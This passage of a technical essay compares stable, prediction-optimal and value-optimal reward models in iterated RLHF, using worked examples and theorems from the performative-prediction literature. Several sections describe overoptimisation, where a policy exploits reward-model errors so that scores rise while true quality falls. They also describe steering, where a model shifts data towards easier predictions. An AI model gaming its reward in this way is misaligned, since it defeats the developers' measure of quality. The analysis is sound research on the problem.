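# Performative stability and performative optimality for learned reward models

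## How a reward model changes the data it is later trained on

A reward model is a neural network that gives numerical scores to a language model's responses. Developers train it on human judgements, then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to earn more reward. Developers use this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers in ways people like. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. Training with a reward model changes the policy's responses, and developers commonly gather new judgements on the new responses and train the reward model again. Each reward model therefore partly determines the training data of the next.

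Forecasters worried about this kind of feedback long before machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast undermines itself by changing what people do. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that if outcomes respond continuously to forecasts, at least one forecast would still come true after publication. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts this history as background to a theory of learned models that alter what they predict.

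*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the theory and distinguished two properties one might want in a model whose use changes the data. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its use produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data its own use would produce. A model can have one property without the other. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) applied both definitions to reward models, which add a further complication because low prediction error is not the developer's ultimate goal.

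### The training loop

A round of RLHF starts from a reference policy, usually a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The policy writes two responses to each of many prompts and a human judge picks the better one. The developers then fit the reward model to these choices, as a rule with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the formula gives response y₀ this chance of winning against y₁:

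P(y₀ beats y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. A one-point lead gives a response a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a three-point lead gives it a 95 per cent chance. Fitting adjusts the reward model's parameters, φ, to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over those choices. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a given prompt would not change them, but multiplying all the scores by ten would turn mild preferences into near-certainties.

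Next the developers train the policy to earn high scores, with a brake. They subtract a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and they measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. The policy π then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where τ is the strength of the penalty (many papers write β for it). This problem has an exact solution, and Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, build their analysis on it:

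π_φ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

Each response's new probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. A smaller τ means stronger optimisation. Real training runs only approximate this formula, but it shows how scores affect the policy's behaviour.

Some developers collect comparisons only between responses from the initial policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls this offline RLHF. In the paper's periodic version, the latest policy generates the responses for the next 400 batches of 64 comparisons, and the researchers then train a new reward model and a new policy on all the data gathered so far. In the online version, they update the reward model and the policy after every batch.

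Developers usually collect new data and retrain a reward model because it was trained on too few of the kinds of responses the policy now produces. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that reward models became less reliable at high scores and attributed this to a shortage of data there. The team had crowdworkers talk to the best available policy, mixed the new comparisons with the old, and trained again. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), they typically repeated this cycle every week.

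The data can change enough between rounds to make a reward model much less accurate. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tested each reward model on the latest batch of comparisons in its training data and on later batches. For comparisons taken from finished conversations, the September 2024 reward model agreed with the annotators 72.5 per cent of the time on its own batch and 57.2 per cent on October's. Retraining with October's data raised agreement on the October batch to 72.1 per cent, but the new model's agreement on November's was 55.7 per cent. For comparisons that annotators made while chatting live, the September model's agreement on the October batch was 50.3 per cent, no better than guessing.

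The policy caused only part of that fall. Over those months the product also gained new features, its traffic changed, and annotators compared responses from a pool of models rather than just the newest one. The theory of performative prediction isolates one cause, the effect of the deployed model on the data.

### Stable and prediction-optimal reward models

Suppose a developer trains a policy on the reward model with parameters φ, lets it answer prompts, and has people judge the answers. The induced distribution, D(φ), is the resulting mixture of prompts, responses and judgements. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) holds the prompts fixed, so only the responses vary with the policy. In a live product, the prompts may also change as users learn what the assistant is good for.

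Comparing reward models requires a quantity with two slots. Let L(φ, φ′) be the average prediction loss of reward model φ′ on the data that φ induces. The first slot holds the reward model that trained the policy, and the second holds the one doing the predicting. Perdomo and colleagues call this the decoupled performative risk, because it separates a model's two roles. Both definitions follow from it:

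- A stable reward model φ_S minimises L(φ_S, φ′) over all φ′. On the data it has induced, no other reward model predicts better, so a refit returns φ_S.
- A prediction-optimal reward model φ_P minimises L(φ, φ) over all φ. Here both slots change together, and each candidate faces the data that it would itself induce.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) pictures L as the height of a landscape over a square, with the first slot along one side and the second along the other. Every deployed reward model sits on the diagonal, where the two slots are equal. The prediction-optimal model φ_P is the lowest point on the diagonal. A model φ_S is stable if no point is lower than its own along the line where the first slot is fixed at φ_S and only the second varies. Since both models lie on the diagonal, L(φ_P, φ_P) can never exceed L(φ_S, φ_S), but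 the definitions don't require the two to be equal.

A refit in this strict sense uses only new judgments of the current policy's outputs. Most of the loops just described combine old comparisons with new ones, so each reward model differs less from the previous one.

### A coin that follows its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues show the gap with a biased coin. A feature x is either +1 or −1. The model has one parameter, φ, and predicts heads with probability ½ + φx. The coin lands heads with probability ½ + μx + εφx, where μ is the coin's bias without the prediction's influence and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the coin's probability of heads. The model's loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails).

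Suppose μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and x = 1. With φ = 0, the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and the best fit to that data is φ = 0.2. But using φ = 0.2 raises the frequency of heads to 74 per cent, so the next fit gives 0.24, the one after that gives 0.248, and the sequence converges to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. (Refitting does not converge in every problem.) At φ = 0.25, the model predicts heads 75 per cent of the time, and the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The model is stable, and its predictions are calibrated, meaning they match the frequencies. Its loss is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, all of it due to the randomness of the coin.

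The prediction-optimal model minimizes the loss with the same φ in both arguments, L(φ, φ) = 0.25 − 0.4φ + 0.6φ². The minimum is at φ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. This model predicts heads with probability 0.833 when the true probability is 0.767. Its prediction is off by nearly seven percentage points, but its loss, 0.1833, is lower than that of the calibrated model.

| Parameter φ | Predicted chance of heads (x = 1) | True chance of heads | Loss on its own data |
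|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200, the fit that ignores feedback | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| 0.250, stable | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| 0.267, one refit after the optimum | 0.767 | 0.753 | 0.1860 |
| 0.333, prediction-optimal | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

Squared error is the variance of the coin plus the square of the model's mistake. The exaggerated forecast adds 0.0044 through the mistake, but it also moves the coin further from even odds, which makes the coin easier to predict and lowers the variance from 0.1875 to 0.1789. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which lowers the loss by fitting the data as they are, from steering, which lowers it by moving the data to where they are easier to fit. The advantage of the parameter 0.333 comes entirely from steering. Its loss on the data that the stable model induces would be 0.1944, which is worse than the stable model's 0.1875, but the shift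 that it causes lowers its loss by 0.0111, to 0.1833.

The third row of the table shows a developer who has found the optimum and then refits. The new parameter, 0.267, has a loss of 0.1789 on the current data. Deploying it changes the coin's bias, and the loss rises to 0.1860, which is worse than before the refit. Further refits move the parameter towards 0.25. Each refit lowers the loss on the data available at the time, but the developer ends with a higher loss than at the optimum.

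### Why reward models need a third target

Neither definition depends on whether heads is a good result. That may be acceptable for a forecaster, but a developer builds reward models to get a good policy, and prediction loss does not measure how good the policy is, even after the policy has adapted.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested its final reward model on three sets of comparisons. The first came mostly from early models, the second from models that sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, and the third from policies that the repeated loop had produced. The reward model's accuracy was 74, 70 and 67 per cent, respectively. Response quality rose in the same order by the reward model's own scores, and crowdworkers also clearly preferred the later policies. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy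 to good responses being harder to tell apart than responses of mixed quality. If so, a developer who aimed for the lowest induced prediction loss would have reason to see the improvement in responses as a setback.

A reward model's score can also be misleadingly high, as it was for the twelfth version of Meta's chat model. The reward model that Nie and colleagues had fitted to user traffic rated the new version better in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, well above the 50 to 65 per cent typical of versions that succeeded. But in a live test with users, the breadth of engagement rose by only 0.05 per cent and its depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Researchers use the term overoptimisation for cases where the reward-model score rises while the true quality of the outputs stalls or falls.

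So a third target is necessary. Let U(x, y) be the true worth of a response by whatever standard the developer cares about. Gauthier and colleagues also distinguish this from the reward model's score. The policy value of a reward model, V(φ), is the average of U over the responses of the policy that the reward model produces. A value-optimal reward model maximises V(φ). The developer chooses the standard, which may be questionable; Meta's was engagement. The labels "prediction-optimal" and "value-optimal" are not established terms. They distinguish two kinds of model that could each be called the best reward model once the policy has adapted.

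In an example from Wang and colleagues, a reward model that overstates the user's preference leads to higher utility than an accurate one. A reference policy answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent of the time. The user values the first at 1 and the second at 2. If the reward model assigns those values and τ = 1, the trained policy gives the neutral response only 23 per cent of the time, because the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference policy, and the user's average utility is 1.23. A reward model that scores the responses 0 and 3 raises the neutral share to 69 per cent and the average utility to 1.69.

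Suppose also that this user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the true values. On comparisons between the two responses, the honest reward model then has a prediction loss of 0.58, while the exaggerating one has a loss of 0.86 even though it produces the better policy. This result depends on leaving the KL penalty out of policy value. A developer who valued closeness to the reference policy for its own sake, at the same rate τ, could not improve on the honest scores. But most developers seem to want the penalty as protection against a faulty reward model, so Wang and colleagues cap the scores to limit exaggeration.

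### What is different when a policy does the responding

In the standard examples of performative prediction, a population responds to the model, such as borrowers who rearrange their finances or drivers who crowd onto the road a navigation system recommends. In RLHF, the policy responds, and it is trained to maximise the reward model's score. Wolf and colleagues liken this to strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better outcome. The policy's response is easier to handle in one respect than a population's, because the developer runs the training and can in principle plan for its result by treating it as a nested optimisation problem.

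The data can also shift far more sharply. Under the exact solution above, a lead of 0.1 points multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 1.1 if τ is 1, and by about 22,000 if τ is 0.01. A tiny change in the reward model can therefore change D(φ) greatly. Wolf and colleagues, whose experiments used a penalty of 0.0001, make this point about RLHF in general, although a finite training run will usually stop well short of the exact solution. Training pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses, some of which score highly only by mistake, so the new data tend to gather around the reward model's overestimates.

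The policy responds only to the reward model's scores, so two reward models with different parameters and identical scores would train identical policies. The version of the theory in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) is therefore a more natural fit than the original, because it measures how far the data move relative to changes in a model's predictions instead of changes in its parameters.

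The notation D(φ) also assumes that the same reward model always induces the same data, whatever came before it. This holds if every round trains a new policy from the same reference policy, but not if developers continue training the last round's policy, because the responses then depend on the whole sequence of earlier reward models. Continuing from the last round's policy is one of the options that Wolf and colleagues tested.

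The coin example is a misleading model of RLHF in one way, because its features stay fixed while the outcomes change: the same x comes up heads more often after a bolder forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a model can shift the features, the outcomes given the features, or both. With reward models, shifts in the features are likely to dominate, since the policy changes which responses people compare. A person who compares two particular responses may well give the same verdict whichever policy wrote them, and Nie and colleagues deliberately kept their annotation guidelines consistent from batch to batch. If verdicts stay the same, a reward model's influence on the data can lower its prediction loss only by leading the policy to produce pairs whose verdicts are easier to predict. Errors about responses that the policy has stopped writing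 will not appear in the new data.

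## The case for retraining until the reward model stops changing

Developers who retrain a reward model every few weeks need a rule for when to stop. One candidate is stability, which, as Perdomo and colleagues point out, would end the need for retraining. The first argument for making stability the goal is that developers can verify whether they have reached it.

### A test that uses only current data

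Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple check for stability, which is to collect data under the model now in use, fit the best model to those data, and see whether the model in use predicts them as well as the new one does. For a reward model, the developer trains the policy on it, has people compare fresh outputs, fits a trial reward model to some of those comparisons, and measures both models' loss on the rest. The check compares losses rather than parameters, which matters for neural networks because two training runs on the same data can end with quite different parameters.

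With the coin that follows its forecast, a developer using the prediction-optimal parameter would need only about 160 flips before the gap between the forecast and the frequency of heads reached twice its standard error. At the stable parameter, 0.25, the developer would never find a better fit, however many flips they observed.

Prediction optimality has no comparable test. The developer would have to know L(φ, φ) for every rival reward model, and each value depends on how people would judge the outputs of a policy that nobody has trained. One batch of judgements is enough to estimate L for any number of predicting models as long as the first argument stays fixed, but estimating L(φ, φ) for each new φ requires training another policy and collecting another batch of judgements.

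Unlike other forecasters, RLHF developers can compute how probable a response would be under a different policy, so they could reweight existing judgements to imitate the data that policy would produce. But strong optimisation turns small differences in score into extreme weights, and the estimate then depends on a handful of judgements.

The optimum can also be hard to find. Perdomo and colleagues show that the induced prediction loss can be concave, meaning its graph bends downwards throughout, even when repeated refitting would converge. A search that moves steadily downhill then ends at an edge of the permitted range, which is not always the edge with the lower loss.

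Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that a model can pass this check even when another model would have lower loss. They compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to change it.

Developers who run the check must also leave out the comparisons from earlier rounds. If they pool ten rounds of equal size, the newest batch is only a tenth of the data, so the reward model can almost stop changing even if it doesn't fit the current outputs.

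### How far a stable model can be from the prediction-optimal one

A developer who settles for stability may give up some prediction loss. Perdomo and colleagues limit how much with a theorem that holds for every stable model φ_S and every prediction-optimal model φ_P:

‖φ_P − φ_S‖ ≤ 2 · L_z · ε / γ

The left side is the straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. The right side contains three constants:

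- ε is the sensitivity. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift in the data by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must carry probability to turn one distribution into another. This shift is at most ε times the distance between the two models' parameters.
- L_z limits how quickly the loss on an example z can change as the example changes. Here an example is a prompt with two responses and a judgement.
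- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. The loss must lie above each of its tangents by at least γ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact, a property called strong convexity.

The proof weighs a cost against a gain. Let d be the distance between φ_S and φ_P, and suppose the developer has deployed φ_S. On the data that φ_S induces, φ_S has the lowest loss, so predicting with φ_P instead raises the loss by at least γd²/2:

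L(φ_S, φ_P) − L(φ_S, φ_S) ≥ γd²/2

Deploying φ_P then moves the data by at most εd, and each unit of movement changes the loss by at most L_z:

L(φ_S, φ_P) − L(φ_P, φ_P) ≤ L_z · ε · d

Because φ_P is prediction-optimal, L(φ_P, φ_P) is no greater than L(φ_S, φ_S). The reduction in loss from shifting the data must therefore be at least as large as the increase from the worse fit, so γd²/2 ≤ L_z · ε · d, and dividing by γd/2 gives the theorem. The bound on the increase grows with the square of the distance d, while the bound on the reduction grows only in proportion to d, so φ_P cannot be very far from φ_S.

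The same two inequalities limit the difference in loss. The loss of φ_P is lower than that of φ_S by at most L_z · ε · d − γd²/2, which is no more than (L_z · ε)²/(2γ) for any d. This bound shrinks with the square of ε, so halving the sensitivity cuts it to a quarter. Perdomo and colleagues give a looser bound, which shrinks roughly in proportion to ε when ε is small.

For the coin, γ is 2, ε is 0.2, and L_z is 1 as long as the predictions stay between 0 and 1. The theorem's bound on the distance between the two parameters is 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.083. The loss can differ by at most 0.01 and actually differs by 0.0042. With ε at 0.02, the bound on the distance falls to 0.02 and the actual distance to 0.004. With feedback that weak, a developer concerned only with prediction would have little reason to look for anything better than a stable model.

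Feedback is often much stronger for reward models. Consider a prompt with two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, and let φ be the first response's reward minus the second's. Under the exact solution for the policy, the first response has probability 1/(1 + exp(−φ/τ)). This probability changes fastest at φ = 0, where its slope with respect to φ is 1/(4τ). If the distance between the two responses is one unit, ε is 0.25 when τ is 1. With τ = 0.0001, the penalty that Wolf and colleagues used, ε is 2,500, and the theorem's bound on the distance is too large to be informative.

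The curvature γ is also a problem. For a Bradley–Terry comparison, the curvature of the loss with respect to the score gap is P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that the first response wins. It is 0.25 when the scores are equal and 0.045 when they differ by three points, and it approaches zero as the gap grows. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero.

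For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on the squared distance of the parameters from their starting values. Under further conditions, including ε below 1, repeated refitting then converges to a model whose induced loss is within an amount of order √ε/(1 − ε) of the minimum. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not guarantee this result for real reward models, though it can still indicate which factors matter. The theorem also bounds only the distance from the prediction-optimal model, which may itself produce a poor policy.

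### What an ideal refit would learn

Another argument for stability needs no limit on ε. It applies when the policy changes which responses people compare but not their verdicts. Suppose that judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with scores r*(x, y), the true judgement function, and make four assumptions:

1. Some parameters φ* give the reward model exactly the scores r*.
2. Training the policy does not change how people judge a given pair of responses.
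3. The developer has unlimited comparisons, so a refit minimises the exact average loss.
4. The policy gives every response to every prompt some probability. Under the exact solution this holds for any response the reference policy could write, provided the scores are finite, because an exponential is never zero.

Take a single pair first. If judges prefer y₀ with probability p and a reward model predicts probability q, its expected loss is

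−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the loss that remains even with a perfect prediction, because people disagree with one another and judge inconsistently. The second term is the KL divergence between the true and predicted chances of the two verdicts. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p.

A refit averages this loss over all pairs in the data. If the policy writes the two responses independently, a pair's weight w_φ is the frequency of the prompt multiplied by π_φ(y₀ | x) and π_φ(y₁ | x). Writing p* for the judges' probability and q_φ′ for the prediction of reward model φ′,

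L(φ, φ′) = Σ w_φ · H(p*) + Σ w_φ · KL(p* ‖ q_φ′)

The first sum does not depend on φ′, the reward model being fitted. The second sum cannot be less than zero, and it equals zero when φ′ = φ*. So φ* minimises the loss on the data induced by every reward model φ, including φ* itself, and is therefore stable.

Could some other reward model also be stable? Suppose φ_S is. Then φ_S minimises the second sum on its own data, and the minimum is zero, since φ* achieves that. Every weight is positive, so the sum can be zero only if every divergence in it is zero. This means that φ_S predicts the judges' probabilities correctly for every pair. In the Bradley–Terry formula, equal probabilities require equal gaps between scores:

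r_S(x, y₀) − r_S(x, y₁) = r*(x, y₀) − r*(x, y₁)

Rearranging gives r_S(x, y) = r*(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) depends only on the prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot reveal c(x). It doesn't affect the policy either, because it multiplies every response's unnormalized probability by the same factor, exp(c(x)/τ), which normalization removes. All stable reward models therefore train the same policy.

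The uniqueness step doesn't require the data to come from φ_S. Refitting on data from any reward model, however bad, gives r* up to the same harmless c(x), so one refit is enough. The coin needed several refits because its chance of heads kept changing. Under these assumptions, the judges' probabilities stay fixed no matter how much the policy changes between rounds.

This is a strong result for a stopping rule, because a reward model that passed the check would correctly represent what people prefer, even among responses the policy almost never produces. It might not have the lowest induced prediction loss, since the first sum depends on φ through the weights and a different reward model might make it smaller. But a defender of stability can fairly count this in its favour, because the developer could get the lower loss only by deploying a reward model that misrepresents what people prefer.

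However, the same assumptions also make retraining unnecessary. The reference policy, too, gives every response some probability, so the first reward model, fitted before any reinforcement learning, would already match r*. In practice, retraining helps largely because data are limited. A response that the policy gives once in 100,000 answers appears in about one comparison in 50,000, so a round of comparisons on 1,000 prompts, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, would almost certainly miss it. New rounds collect judgements on the current policy's outputs, where the reward model's mistakes do the most immediate damage. That is a good reason to retrain, but the proof does not guarantee that a reward model refitted to limited data is accurate on other responses.

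### Whether a stable reward model can be overoptimised

In an appendix to the first version of their paper, Wolf and colleagues remark that a stable reward model "would not be over-optimised". They offer this as an intuition, without a proof.

Wolf and colleagues attribute overoptimisation to policy training, which makes the reward model score outputs unlike those it was trained on. A stable reward model does not have this problem, because it already fits the outputs of the policy trained against it as well as any model of its class could. If the policy were exploiting a mistake that the judges noticed and the reward model could learn to correct, the next refit would correct it, so the reward model would not have been stable.

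However, a reward model may be unable to learn the correction. Suppose that three-quarters of prompts ask for an explanation and the rest ask for a single fact. The policy can give a long or a short answer, and the reference policy gives each half the time. For explanations, the judges' true score for the long answer is one point higher than for the short one, so the long answer wins 73 per cent of comparisons. For facts, it is five points lower, so the long answer wins only 0.7 per cent. The reward model can only use length, so it gives long answers the same lead on every prompt.

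Long answers win 55 per cent of all comparisons with short ones, and the reward model fits this best by scoring long answers 0.20 points higher. It treats all prompts alike, so the policy does too, and the proportion of explanations to facts in these comparisons never changes. Every refit therefore gives 0.20 again. The reward model is stable, and it correctly predicts that long answers will win 55 per cent of the time.

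Training the policy with τ = 0.05 makes it give the long answer to 98 per cent of prompts. If short answers score zero, the average reward-model score rises from 0.10 to 0.20. But the judges' true scores for long answers are half a point lower on average than for short ones, because the large loss on facts outweighs the small gain on explanations. The average true score therefore falls from −0.25 to −0.49, which is overoptimisation even though the reward model is perfectly stable.

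| Predictor, on comparisons of a long with a short answer | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Even odds every time | 0.693 |
| The stable reward model, which registers only length | 0.688 |
| A reward model that can also tell the prompts apart | 0.447 |

A stable reward model is the best fit in its class on the outputs it induces. In this case the best fit is barely better than guessing, and the policy it produces is worse than the developer's initial policy. Wolf and colleagues' remark holds under the four assumptions above if the judges' scores are also the standard of quality, but it does not follow from the definition of stability. It holds under those conditions because the stable model's scores then track quality exactly.

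A developer can guard against this failure by fitting a more capable trial model when running the check. In the example, a trial model that took the prompts as input would reach a loss of 0.447, which would show that the deployed model was missing something. A more capable model would not help if the judges themselves made the mistake, for example by preferring confident answers to correct ones. It would learn that preference accurately and pass every later check, while the policy learned to sound confident.

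## The case for minimising prediction error after the policy has adapted

A stable reward model only has to be the best predictor on the data it induced. Supporters of the prediction-optimal reward model instead want to compare each candidate's prediction error after the policy has adapted to that candidate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) supports this view with an example in which retraining converges to the worst model available.

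### Retraining towards the highest loss

Their Proposition 2.1 states that a problem can have a strongly convex loss and a single stable model, and that this model can still have the highest induced loss of all, by as large a margin as one likes. The proof constructs such a problem, which needs only one parameter. A model with parameter φ, between −10 and 10, induces a single data value, z = εφ. Its loss on a value z is

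ℓ(z; φ) = −βφz + γφ²/2

As before, γ is the curvature of the loss in the parameter φ. The smoothness constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss in φ can change as the data change. Let γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75. The best fit to any value z is φ = z, so each retraining multiplies the parameter by 0.75. The induced loss is −0.75φ² + 0.5φ² = −0.25φ².

| Retrainings so far | Parameter φ | Loss on the data φ induces | Loss of the next refit on the same data |
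|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −25.0 | −28.1 |
| 1 | 7.5 | −14.1 | −15.8 |
| 2 | 5.63 | −7.9 | −8.9 |
| 5 | 2.37 | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| 10 | 0.56 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each refit lowers the loss on the existing data but raises it after deployment, as happened when the developer refitted the coin's optimal model. In the first round, the loss falls from −25 to −28.1, then rises to −14.1 after deployment. The parameter converges to 0, the only stable value, where the induced loss is at its maximum. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem limits the distance between stable and prediction-optimal models, but the limit here is 15. All permitted parameters are within 10 of the stable one, so the theorem rules out none of them.

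Two thresholds for ε explain the example. A refit finds the φ′ at which L(φ, φ′) has zero slope in φ′. Moving the deployed parameter by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes that slope by at most εβ. Because the loss curves upwards by at least γ, the best fit moves by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this shift is less than one unit, so successive refits get closer together and retraining converges.

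Changing φ changes both arguments of the induced loss L(φ, φ), so its curvature is the curvature in the first argument, plus the curvature in the second, plus twice an interaction term. The curvature in the second argument is at least γ, and the interaction term can be as low as −εβ. If the curvature in the first argument is not negative, the total is at least γ − 2εβ, so the induced loss is convex whenever ε is no more than γ/(2β). In the example, the threshold for retraining to converge is 1 and the threshold for convexity is 0.5. At 0.75, retraining converges but the induced loss is concave.

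Miller and colleagues control the curvature in the first argument with an assumption called mixture dominance. It applies when one deployed model's parameters are a weighted average of two others'. Any fixed predictor's loss on that model's data must then be no higher than the same weighted average of its losses on the other two models' data. A policy that switches abruptly between answers can violate this assumption. For example, the policy might give answer A under one reward model, but B under another and under the model halfway between them. A predictor that does badly only on B would then have a higher loss on the halfway model's data than its average loss on the other two models' data.

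Some problems are convex no matter how strong the feedback is. In one of the paper's examples, a forecast of an election margin discourages people from voting and shifts the margin by an amount linear in the forecaster's parameters. If the forecast is also linear in the parameters, then the error is linear too, and the squared error is convex. Policies trained under a KL penalty respond exponentially to scores, so this exception doesn't cover them.

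The loss in Proposition 2.1 is also an unusual measure of prediction. With γ = β = 1 it equals (φ − z)²/2 − z²/2. The first part is half the squared error, which is zero at the stable model because the prediction and the outcome are both 0. The second part depends only on the data, so refitting the model cannot lower it, and it accounts for the whole advantage of φ = 10. The stable model is therefore a bad choice only if the developer has a reason to want large values of z. The same question arises for reward models, whose prediction loss also has a part that depends only on the data.

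### The reward-model version

In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) made a similar case for RLHF. They argued that existing methods use the wrong objective for the reward model because those methods treat the comparisons as fixed, even though the policy that wrote the responses depends on the reward model. They proposed a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another. The inner problem finds the best policy for a given reward model. The outer problem chooses the reward model, taking into account how the policy will adapt to it.

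For RLHF, their outer objective is the average log-probability that the reward model assigns to people's actual verdicts on pairs of outputs from its own policy. Maximising that is the same as minimising

L(φ, φ) = E[−log P_φ(the preferred response beats the other)]

where π_φ writes both responses. This is the induced prediction loss, so the solution is the prediction-optimal reward model.

Ordinary retraining follows only part of the slope of this objective. Let ℓ be the loss on one comparison between y₀ and y₁. Since φ affects both the loss on each comparison and the frequency of that comparison, the product rule gives two terms:

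∇L(φ, φ) = E[∇ℓ] + E[ℓ · (∇log π_φ(y₀ | x) + ∇log π_φ(y₁ | x))]

The first term improves predictions on the responses the policy currently generates, and retraining uses only this term. The second measures how a change in the reward model changes which responses the policy generates. There is no third term for people's verdicts, because the formulation assumes that people judge a given pair the same way whatever φ is.

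At a stable model away from the edge of the permitted range, the first term is zero, so the slope equals the second term. Unless the second term is also zero, some small step away from the stable model lowers the induced loss.

The exact solution for a policy with a KL penalty shows which way that step goes. Under that solution,

∇log π_φ(y | x) = (1/τ) · (∇r(x, y) − the average of ∇r(x, y′) over the policy's responses y′)

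If the developer can adjust each response's score separately, gradient descent using the omitted term lowers the score of any response whose comparisons have above-average loss for that prompt, and raises the scores of responses whose comparisons are easy to predict. The factor 1/τ makes this effect stronger as the KL penalty weakens.

Chakraborty and colleagues worked on robot control, where no such formula for the policy exists. Expected reward has zero slope at the optimal policy, both before and after a small change in the reward. They differentiated this condition to find how the policy moves, but the calculation involves inverting a matrix of second derivatives. Their algorithm uses a policy trained for a limited number of steps in place of the optimal one, and their experiments used first-order approximations.

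The researchers tested their method on simulated robots that had to walk, run, open a door or press a button. Programs, rather than people, compared pairs of movement sequences using the task's true reward, with some noise, short-sightedness and mistakes added to resemble human judgement. The researchers compared their method with PEBBLE, an established way of learning from preferences, and with PEBBLE combined with SURF, which adds automatically labelled and altered data. They plotted the true reward each robot earned, averaged over five runs. Their method needed up to 63 per cent fewer samples to solve a task. After half a million steps in the door task, the robot arm trained with their method opened the door, while the one trained with PEBBLE got stuck.

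These results measure policy value and don't show that the better policies came from reward models with lower induced loss. The comparison with SURF also used limited altered data, and the researchers acknowledge that more data could improve SURF significantly. Still, the experiments are some evidence that accounting for the policy's response can help when the judges apply the true standard.

### Removing the inner problem

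Inverting a matrix of second derivatives is impractical for a language model with billions of parameters. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, avoided it by solving the formula for the trained policy backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = τ · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + c(x)

The term c(x) depends only on the prompt and, as before, does not affect comparisons. Every policy then has an implied reward model for which it is the best policy, so the developer can search over policies directly without solving the inner problem.

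Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the same substitution. DPO normally keeps the comparisons fixed, but when the policy being trained also writes the responses, the gradient has a second term, the counterpart of the one that Chakraborty and colleagues found missing from retraining. Ding and colleagues interpret this term as encouraging the policy to write response pairs that are as diverse as possible, which they regard as useful exploration. The term increases the probability of pairs for which the implied reward model predicts the verdict well.

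In the SAIL tests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, GPT-4 compared the trained policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Standard DPO won 39.1 per cent of these comparisons. SAIL won 50.4 per cent when the policy labelled its own new responses and 47.2 per cent when a separate reward model labelled them.

Both SAIL versions used new responses and the additional gradient term. The main baseline used neither, because the researchers ruled out repeated DPO as too expensive. The comparison therefore does not isolate the benefit of anticipating the policy's response. The best runs also did not minimise the full induced loss. In tuning experiments on a smaller model, they used a weight of 0.2 or 0.3 for the additional term and 0.3 for the new distribution. Weights above 0.4 for the additional term could make training unstable when the policy labelled its own responses.

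Later work relaxes some of the mathematical requirements. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) replaces the requirement that the policy be optimal with a penalty for falling short of optimality, which needs only first derivatives. *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the derivations of DPO and SAIL treat the policy as a table with a separate entry for every response. A neural network shares its parameters among responses, so the exact correspondence between rewards and policies need not hold. The paper proves convergence for a method that avoids this assumption, but includes no experiments. Both papers make the nested problem easier to solve, but they don't settle whether prediction loss belongs at the outer level.

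### Steering towards predictable answers

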